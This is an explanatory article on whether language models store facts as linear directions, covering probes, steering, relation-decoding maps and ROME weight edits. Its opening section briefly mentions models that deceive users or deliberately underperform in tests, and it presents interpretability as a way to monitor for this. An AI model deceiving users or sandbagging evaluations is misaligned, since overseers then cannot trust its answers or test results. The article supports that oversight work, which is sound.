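# Whether language models store facts as directions that can be read and edited one at a time

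## What it means for a fact to be stored as a direction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. It acquires knowledge through training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. The trained model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although it contains no table of capitals that a person could open and correct. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs, often assume that a fact or concept inside the network is a direction in a space of numbers. If they are right, someone who finds the direction can use it to read the concept, or change it without changing anything else.

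Safety researchers have practical reasons to hope that facts can be read and edited one at a time. A model can deceive its users or deliberately underperform in a test, so studying only its answers may miss dangerous behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators also look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. It also discusses removing hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, while preserving the model's other abilities. Both tasks require precision, because a monitor that responds to the wrong concept raises false alarms, and an imprecise edit damages knowledge or abilities that should have been kept.

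### From text to activations

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. It keeps one vector at each word position, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream is the sum of the word's initial vector and every layer's contribution so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another only through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one word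 position for a given input. Often it is a snapshot of the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, mixes what it finds in the streams there, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. In the France example, a head at the last word can fetch information from the position of "France". The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the arithmetic. A neuron has a fixed list of input weights *k* and a fixed output vector *v*. It takes the dot product of the stream *x* with *k* (multiply matching entries, then add up) and passes the result through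 a simple non-linear function *g*:

*n* = *g*(*x* · *k*)

When the neuron fires with strength *n*, it adds *n* times *v* to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that word's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. So components throughout the model take information out of the stream by weighted sums and put it in by addition. Elhage and colleagues call these operations reading and writing, and the terms are now common.

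### Concepts as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents, such as "this is a city". A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. If a feature is a direction, the dot product of an activation with that vector measures the feature, so it is high for "Paris" and low for "Tuesday". An activation is then a sum of such vectors. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris" as a sum of concepts that might include France, capital cities and art but is unlikely to include baseball.

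The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a relation between words often appeared as a roughly constant offset between word vectors in an earlier kind of language model. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". The model learned this from predicting words in news text, with no instruction about gender or royalty. To measure the regularity, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", computed *b* − *a* + *c*, and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. The best vectors got 39.6% right, where guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy was much higher for verbs (62%) than for adjectives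 (24%).

GloVe, a later and widely used set of vectors from 2014, did better on a test of this kind, with a reported score of 75%. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a larger and more balanced test called BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe vectors that they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS. The older test overstated how well the method worked, since more than half of its questions about meaning were about countries and their capitals, which is an easy relation. Another set of vectors that they examined in detail scored 79% on capitals at its best setting and 0% on animals and their homes (fox, den) at every setting. The scoring was also lenient because the method excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers,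 so it cannot wrongly answer "king" instead of "queen".

Gladkova and colleagues note that a low score here may mean that the vectors don't contain the relation, or that they contain it in a form that a constant offset cannot retrieve. Either way, the famous example was a poor guide to how well a constant offset works for the average relation.

### What the hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis applies the idea to modern networks. In the wording that Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

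Saying that facts are stored as directions is ambiguous. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that it could mean that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or only that some are (the weak form). One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several, including days of the week, which lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues object that nothing can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". They prefer claims about one feature, in one model, at one location in the network, on one dataset. This specificity matters because two studies may both report a "gender" direction when one has compared "king" with "queen" and the other has examined stereotypes in sentences about nurses.

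"Linear" is ambiguous as well. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three senses:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a weighted sum of the activation gives the value of the concept, for instance whether the next word will be French or English.
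- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept, and changes no other. The output switches from English to French, and a sentence about a woman stays about a woman.

The last sense is the most demanding, and anyone editing a model needs its final clause to hold. That clause applies only to concepts that can vary independently of each other, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable because every combination of the two exists, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot make both switches at once.

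Park and colleagues prove that the three senses fit together, but only for the last step of the network. The measurement sense is almost automatic there because the model's score for a word is a dot product. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore the dot product of the final activation with one fixed vector, the difference between the two words' output vectors. There is no such guarantee for the middle layers, yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments mostly report the clearest linear structure there. They consider the reason an open problem.

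Even at the last step, the vector used to read a concept and the vector used to change it are different kinds of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, illustrate this with a change of coordinates. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, a vector added to the activation must double its first entry to have the same effect, while a vector used to take a weighted sum must halve its first entry to give the same answer. The two are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length. Park and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that changing coordinates at the last step, with a matching change in the words' output vectors, alters the angles between concepts but leaves every probability the same. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on a choice of how to measure angles that training does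 not determine.

### Four questions about a stored fact

The claim that a model stores a fact as a direction combines four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that the information can be read linearly, that the model uses it, that it is stored in one place, and that it can be changed without changing anything else.

The standard tool for reading is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input (French or English, true or false), and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs, the information is linearly readable from those activations. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit coincidental patterns in the dataset, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing it on data that differ from the training data in relevant ways.

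A probe can work even if the model doesn't use what the probe found. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could include maleness in its weighted sum. The information may also be a by-product in the stream that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. Showing use requires causal intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight and observing the output. In steering, a common form of intervention, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding the "French" direction makes the model write French, later layers respond to that direction.

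Steering a model along a single direction works on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs it does nothing or shifts the behaviour the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in the chat model Llama 2 7B, using 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun attributes the failures to one straight direction being too crude an approximation of what the model represents.

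A successful intervention is weak evidence of where the information sits. Braun derived steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt, and the vectors pointed in distinct directions yet performed about equally well, so finding one direction that works doesn't show that it is the only one. What a layer writes into the residual stream also stays there until another layer removes it. A vector written at layer 5 may still be present at layer 20, and an intervention at any layer in between can succeed without showing which weights produced the vector. Finding the layers, positions, neurons or weights that hold a piece of knowledge is called localisation, and it requires separate experiments.

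Even if localisation also succeeds, the same weights may be used for other knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues consider it possible that pieces of knowledge belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make any one of them hard to isolate. This matters for knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact and keeps its other answers.

### Two directions at 60 degrees

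A toy model with two-dimensional activations shows why changing one concept also changes another when their directions overlap. The model represents "about France" along *f* = (1, 0) and "about cooking" along *c* = (0.5, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1 and they are 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. Later layers read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector.

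If someone steers the model towards France by adding 4*f*, the France reading rises by 4. The cooking reading also rises, by 4 × 0.5 = 2, because the two directions overlap. A cooking monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would then go off on a text about French tax law. This kind of false reading is called interference.

With two concepts, it is possible to change one reading without changing the other. The vector *w* = (1, −0.58) has a dot product of 1 with *f* and 0 with *c*, so adding 4*w* raises the France reading by 4 without changing the cooking reading. But *w* points 30 degrees away from *f*, so the best vector for writing France differs from the best vector for reading it. Park and colleagues' definition requires a vector that changes one concept to have a zero dot product with the reading vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of it.

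This remedy fails when the toy model has a third concept. If "about sport" also has a direction in the same plane, a vector that leaves both cooking and sport unchanged must be perpendicular to two different lines, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. Researchers generally suppose that real language models have far more concepts than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so *How to track your tangent space* requires only that the directions be nearly perpendicular. At 85 degrees, writing 4 units along one direction would shift the reading of the other by about 0.35 instead of 2. That shift is tolerable for one neighbour, but less so when the same edit also slightly shifts thousands of other concepts.

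## Decoding a fact with one linear map: countries, capitals and chief executives

Adding a constant offset to a country's word vector was often enough to get to its capital, though this method failed for many other relations. A transformer gets from "France" to "Paris" through many layers of mostly non-linear computation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single linear map could approximate that computation. It could for about half of the relations they tried, including countries' capitals but not companies' chief executives. Several later papers try to explain the difference.

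### One matrix for a whole relation

Hernandez and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. When it processes "The capital of France is", the early layers add information about France at the position of "France", and later layers move some of it to the last position. Let *s* be the activation at the subject's last token (a word or piece of a word) after some chosen layer, and *o* the final activation at the last position. The layers in between compute a complicated function, *o* = *F*(*s*). The proposed replacement is

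*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

where *W* is a matrix, *b* is a fixed vector and β is a single number. Mathematicians call a map of this form affine. The same *W* and *b* have to work for every country, including countries that played no part in estimating them.

Hernandez and colleagues did not train *W*. They calculated it from the model's derivatives. The Jacobian *J* of *F* at a given subject is a table of slopes: each entry gives the rate at which one number in *o* changes as one number in *s* rises. Around a subject *s*₀, the Jacobian gives a straight-line approximation:

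*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Js* + [*F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀]

This is exact at *s*₀ and usually gets worse further away. They computed *J* and the constant in square brackets for eight subjects, each time putting the other seven facts in the prompt as examples, and averaged the results to get *W* and *b*. (The Jacobian lens, a more recent tool, also averages derivatives, but over many unrelated contexts.)

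The averaged slopes were too shallow. The model's output changed about four times as much from one country to another as *W* predicted. One reason is that transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a derivative predicts the direction of a change better than its magnitude. The factor β corrects for this. With β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, the map matched the model's answer 59% of the time on average, up from 43% without the correction.

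### A made-up example

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the model scores each city by the dot product of *o* with the city's output vector: (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Rome and (0.7, 0.7) for Madrid. Two known facts are enough to estimate the map:

| | France | Italy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject *s* | (1, 3) | (5, 0) | |
| Model's output *o* | (7.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 6.2) | |
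| Jacobian *J*, row by row | (0, 2.2), (0.8, 0) | (0, 1.8), (1.2, 0) | *W* = (0, 2), (1, 0) |
| *Js* | (6.6, 0.8) | (0, 6) | |
| *o* − *Js* | (1.2, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | *b* = (1, 0) |

Spain, which was not used in the estimate, has *s* = (5, 2). With β = 1, *Ws* is (4, 5), and adding *b* gives (5, 5). Paris and Rome then score 5 each and Madrid scores 7, so the decoded capital is Madrid.

The map worked because the two Jacobians were similar. If Italy's had been the exact negative of France's, *W* would have been zero and the map would have given the same answer for every country. A relation is linear in this sense if its Jacobian is roughly the same for every subject.

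### Which relations the map decodes

The full test covered more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations. Of these relations, 26 were factual and the rest concerned common sense, grammar and social stereotypes. Hernandez and colleagues scored the map only on subjects for which the model answered correctly. Faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which the map's top word matches the model's, judged by the first token of the answer. The map matched the model on more than half of the subjects in 48% of the relations. The last column below gives the success rate of an edit that runs the map backwards.

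| Relation (GPT-J) | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
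| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The worst failures were mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J named the right chief executive for dozens of companies, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these failures. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure spread over several layers. They also tried simpler linear methods, including a constant offset, like the one between "king" and "queen", and a regression trained on eight examples. These generally did worse, and none got above 6% on chief executives.

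A better method might find linear structure where this one failed. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe detected linear relations that the derivative method had missed. But their questions, such as whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, have only a few possible answers, so the result is weak evidence about chief executives. The probe also reproduced Llama's answers about tense closely, but Gemma's much less closely.

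### Running the map backwards

To test whether the model uses the information that the map decodes, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. If *o* is the output for Miles Davis ("trumpet") and *o′* the output for Cat Stevens ("guitar"), the change to make in the subject's activation is

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o′* − *o*)

They added Δ*s* at the position of "Miles Davis" and let the model continue. It wrote that Miles Davis plays the "guitar live with his band".

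In practice they could not use the exact inverse, because it magnifies the directions that the matrix hardly stretches, and those are mostly noise. So they inverted the matrix only along the directions it stretches most, 68 of them for capitals. The edit produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average across relations. For selected relations, it worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole activation with that of the other subject. This is good evidence that later layers use the information the map extracts.

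It is much weaker evidence that a fact can be changed alone. In the made-up example, changing Spain's answer to Rome means moving the map's output from (5, 5) to (1, 5), its output for Italy. The inverse of *W* gives Δ*s* = (0, −2), and Spain's activation becomes (5, 0). This is the same as Italy's activation, so the model would now also give Spain Italy's currency and language. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so a more selective change is possible, but Hernandez and colleagues did not measure whether Miles Davis kept his other attributes. They scored only the answer they had edited and checked informally whether the text stayed fluent. The edit also lasts for only one run of the model, unlike an edit to the weights.

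The map can also decode facts that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence a third time. On 11,891 of these prompts, covering many relations, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time. A monitor built this way could sometimes detect that a model's answer contradicts a fact stored in the model, at least for relations that the map can decode.

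### What the capital map reads

Two later experiments are evidence that the capital map, despite its 88% score, has not found the place where a country's activation encodes its capital. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on OLMo 3 7B, a newer model with public training data, and found the same contrast, with 88% for capitals and 5% for chief executives. The paper then tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model correctly named the capital and the largest city of all 22, but the capital map got only 12 capitals right. Its mistakes included Paris for both Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text.

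Next they replaced *Ws* in the capital map with *Ws* from the largest-city map and kept the capital map's *b*. The modified map still gave 12 correct capitals, while *b* alone gave none. So *b* seems to carry most of the information about which question is being asked, and *Ws* seems to supply information about the country that is useful for both questions.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps gave the right answer more than 70% of the time on a relation they were not built for. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than distinct relations. They also compressed the matrices for all 47 relations into a shared model, going from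 about 788 million numbers to fewer than a million with little loss of accuracy. If capital and largest city depend on the same part of a country's activation, an edit aimed at one could easily change the other.

### Frequent facts and rare facts

Text that mentions France often mentions Paris, while most companies rarely appear alongside their chief executives. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues examined whether this difference in frequency explains which relations are linear. For 25 factual relations from the same dataset, they counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training text of three models. They could reconstruct the order of the training text for two of these, OLMo 7B and OLMo 1B, so they repeated the test at eight points during those models' training. They measured linearity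 by the success rate of the inverted map.

That success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together, against 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Above a certain average count, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

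The stage of training made little difference. A relation that reached the threshold early in training was very likely to have a good linear map already. The smallest model needed the most repetition, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot claim that frequency causes linearity without training new models on altered text. Rohweder and colleagues later found a weaker correlation in OLMo 3, 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. They used a different measure of linearity and counted whole documents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but frequency clearly leaves much of the variation in linearity unexplained.

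### Stored differently, or only less well known?

The frequency result may mean that models store common and rare facts in different ways, or the map may simply work better on facts the model reproduces reliably. The second explanation has some support, since a relation's linearity in OLMo 7B had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's accuracy on it. But some relations don't fit this pattern. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while the edit worked for only 44%; stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. At one point in training, the edit worked for 65% of foods and their countries of origin, although the model answered only 42% of those questions correctly.

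Rohweder and colleagues offer a more specific account, in which a relation is linear if its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. They gave the model the neutral prompt "*X* is known for", used averaged derivatives to list the words that the activation of *X* makes likely, and recorded how high the answer to each factual question ranked. This procedure uses no information about the relation, but its score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the map's faithfulness across 28 relations. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For example, people think of Paris when they hear "France" even if nobody has asked about capitals, but few people's names bring their father's name to mind. The account is compatible with the frequency result, because repetition could plausibly make an answer prominent.

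The test also explains part of the contrast. Maps for chief executives and parents did even worse than prominence predicts, which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to the number of possible answers. Each of these relations has hundreds of names as answers, nearly all of them correct for only one subject. Relations with few possible answers did better than predicted. When the model was asked which university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well while carrying almost no information about any of them.

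These results don't show how the weights store the facts. The map starts from an activation to which earlier layers have already added information, so its accuracy only shows how well one averaged matrix can extract the answer from there. When GPT-J names a chief executive correctly, the fact must be in its weights in some form, and the map's failure only rules out one simple way of retrieving it. Lee and colleagues accordingly list low-frequency relations such as company and chief executive under "representation not found", separately from features with a known non-linear shape. The failure is still a problem for anyone who wants to monitor or edit specialised knowledge, since specialised facts tend to be rare.

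### Facts stated in the prompt

A model can also answer from facts it has just read. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what Bob eats, it might find the fact by Bob's name or by its position as the second fact. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) found that models mostly use position. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, and measured how it changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change over many lists with different names and foods is a direction, which Zhou calls the ordinal vector. When the two facts swapped places, this direction nearly reversed, even though the question still switched from Alice to Bob.

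The main test used lists of four facts with new names and foods. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth.", adding the "first to second" vector when the model is asked about Petra should make it answer "amaranth". Across all pairs of positions, the model switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random directions of the same length almost never caused the switch. The position of the fact explained 66%, 29% and 49% of the variation between questions in the three models, and the position of the person in the list of names explained none. The activations also reflected the order of facts rather than names when the two differed. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and a question about her produced an activation closer to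 "second" than to "third" in at least 96% of cases.

This limits a probe's ability to detect a fact by its content. In the middle-to-late layers where the ordinal vector works, the activation at the end of the question represents something like "the second fact". A probe trained there to detect "pear" would have little to detect, and one that seemed to work might be detecting "second" because pears came second in its training examples. The same direction means "pear" in one prompt and "amaranth" in the next, so interpreting it also requires the list. The content appears at that position only in later layers, after the model has retrieved it. The change is abrupt in Gemma, where the ordinal vector's success rate falls from 44% to zero between one layer and the next. A probe could still detect "pear" at the position where the prompt mentions it, but that would not show that the model had connected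 the pear with Bob.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by order of mention becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models also use the associated word (finding Ann through the pie she loves) and a direct pointer to the answer. Zhou's experiments mostly used short lists with a fixed sentence pattern. In short paragraphs with varied wording, the ordinal vector's success rate fell to 45% in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. A monitor for facts in a long document would therefore have to allow for several ways of retrieving the same fact, and for a mix that changes with the fact's position in the text.

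## Rewriting one fact in the weights: the Eiffel Tower edit

The edit that made a model say Miles Davis played the guitar changed one activation and lasted for one run. A lasting edit has to change the weights, so the editor must first decide which ones. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find the right layer and a formula for rewriting a single fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make a model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The edit does well on their tests, but later experiments cast doubt on whether it works by changing the place where the fact was stored.

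### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for that place with a form of causal intervention called causal tracing. It compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
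3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation, at one layer and position, to its clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

If the third run makes "Seattle" likely again, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where that information passes.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the lost 18.6 percentage points. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The large effect in the middle layers, at a token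 before the end of the prompt, was a new finding.

They then restored only what the MLP layers had added to the stream, or only what attention had added. Restoring a single layer's contribution did almost nothing, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored an activation at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a subject's name into information about the subject.

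From this they proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in an activation that identifies a subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". They also had to restore ten layers at once, an early sign that recall is spread over much of the network's middle.

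### An MLP layer as a memory

Let *k* list how strongly each neuron in an MLP layer fires at one position, and let *W* be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The layer's output is then *Wk*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory in which the key *k* is a pattern of firing that identifies the subject, and the value *v* = *Wk* is the information the layer retrieves about it.

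An older view treats each neuron as a separate memory, with its input weights as the key and its output vector as the value. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this view allows only as many keys as there are neurons, while the view behind ROME allows infinitely many because any pattern of firing can be a key. So a fact need not belong to any particular neuron.

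To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first finds the tower's key, *k*\*. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", records the firing strengths at the last token in one chosen layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL), and averages them. Then, with the weights fixed, an optimiser searches for a value, *v*\*. This vector must make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

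The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *W* is the old matrix and *Ŵ* the new one. *Wk*\* is the layer's current output for the tower, so *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the change the edit must make to that output. The matrix *C* describes which neurons tend to fire, and which fire together, in ordinary text; Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update is "rank one", meaning it is a single column, Λ, multiplied by a single row, but it can still change every entry of the matrix.

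The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. The columns of *K* are the keys already in memory, the columns of *V* are their values, and *C* = *KK*ᵀ. If *W* is the best fit to *WK* ≈ *V*, then *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. The new matrix *Ŵ* should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* exactly, and Lagrange multipliers give *ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives the update. The constraint then determines Λ.

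The same algebra shows what happens to every other input. For a key *k*, the edited layer's output is

*Ŵk* = *Wk* + β(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where β = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

So β is the share of the edit that reaches that input. It is 1 for the tower's own key. Ideally it would also be 1 for every other way of referring to the tower, and 0 for everything else.

A made-up layer with two neurons illustrates the problem. It outputs a score for Paris and a score for Rome, and its matrix before the edit has the rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 0). The first neuron is much more active in ordinary text, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit sets the tower's output to (0, 5).

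| Input | Key | β | Old output (Paris, Rome) | New output (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 2) | 1 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| The tower under another name | (2, 0.5) | 0.4 | (4.25, 0) | (2.25, 2) |
| Louvre | (2, 0) | 0.2 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |

After the edit, the model still places the Louvre in Paris, though by a smaller margin. But it also still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the prompt uses the tower's other name, because only 40% of the edit carries over to that name's key.

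### How well the edit worked

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They applied the same test to rephrased prompts. For specificity, they checked that similar subjects kept their answers; after the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris. These were the results for GPT-2 XL in 2022:

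| Method | Success | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network proposes the change) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures, and it did slightly better on the larger GPT-J. But the test is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 63 on rephrased prompts.

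The generated text also shows that an edit can change other things the model writes about the subject, in both useful and harmful ways. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island was near Loch Lomond. After they edited it to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this harmful kind of change essence drift, and the penalty in the search for *v*\* did not fully prevent it.

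The Eiffel Tower edit looks convincing only when the prompt starts from the tower. *But is it really in Rome?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, reports that the edited model places the tower opposite St Peter's Basilica. The essay also reports that the model writes about the Colosseum when the prompt starts from Rome instead. The new value enters the stream only when the tower's key appears, so a prompt that doesn't mention the tower never retrieves it. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

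Sometimes a single edit, called a disabling edit, ruins the model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied these edits in *Rebuilding ROME*. Benz and colleagues reproduced one by editing GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. For some one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, the denominator in ROME's update formula is so small that the update becomes about a thousand times too large. Gupta and colleagues and another group independently published a corrected version of ROME, in which the China edit no longer damaged the model. The failures therefore came from a flaw in the implementation and are little evidence of how models store facts.

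### Why edits miss reworded names

Edits that fail when a prompt uses another name for the same subject are harder to repair. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Llama 2 7B, such as placing Slovenia in Antarctica, and then changed the prompt. Their test was stricter than the one Meng and colleagues used, because it required the new answer to be the model's top choice.

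| Prompt after a ROME edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 100.0% |
| Rephrased question | 63.8% |
| Rephrased subject ("Republic of Slovenia") | 61.0% |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8% |
| Subject's tokens in random order | 13.0% |

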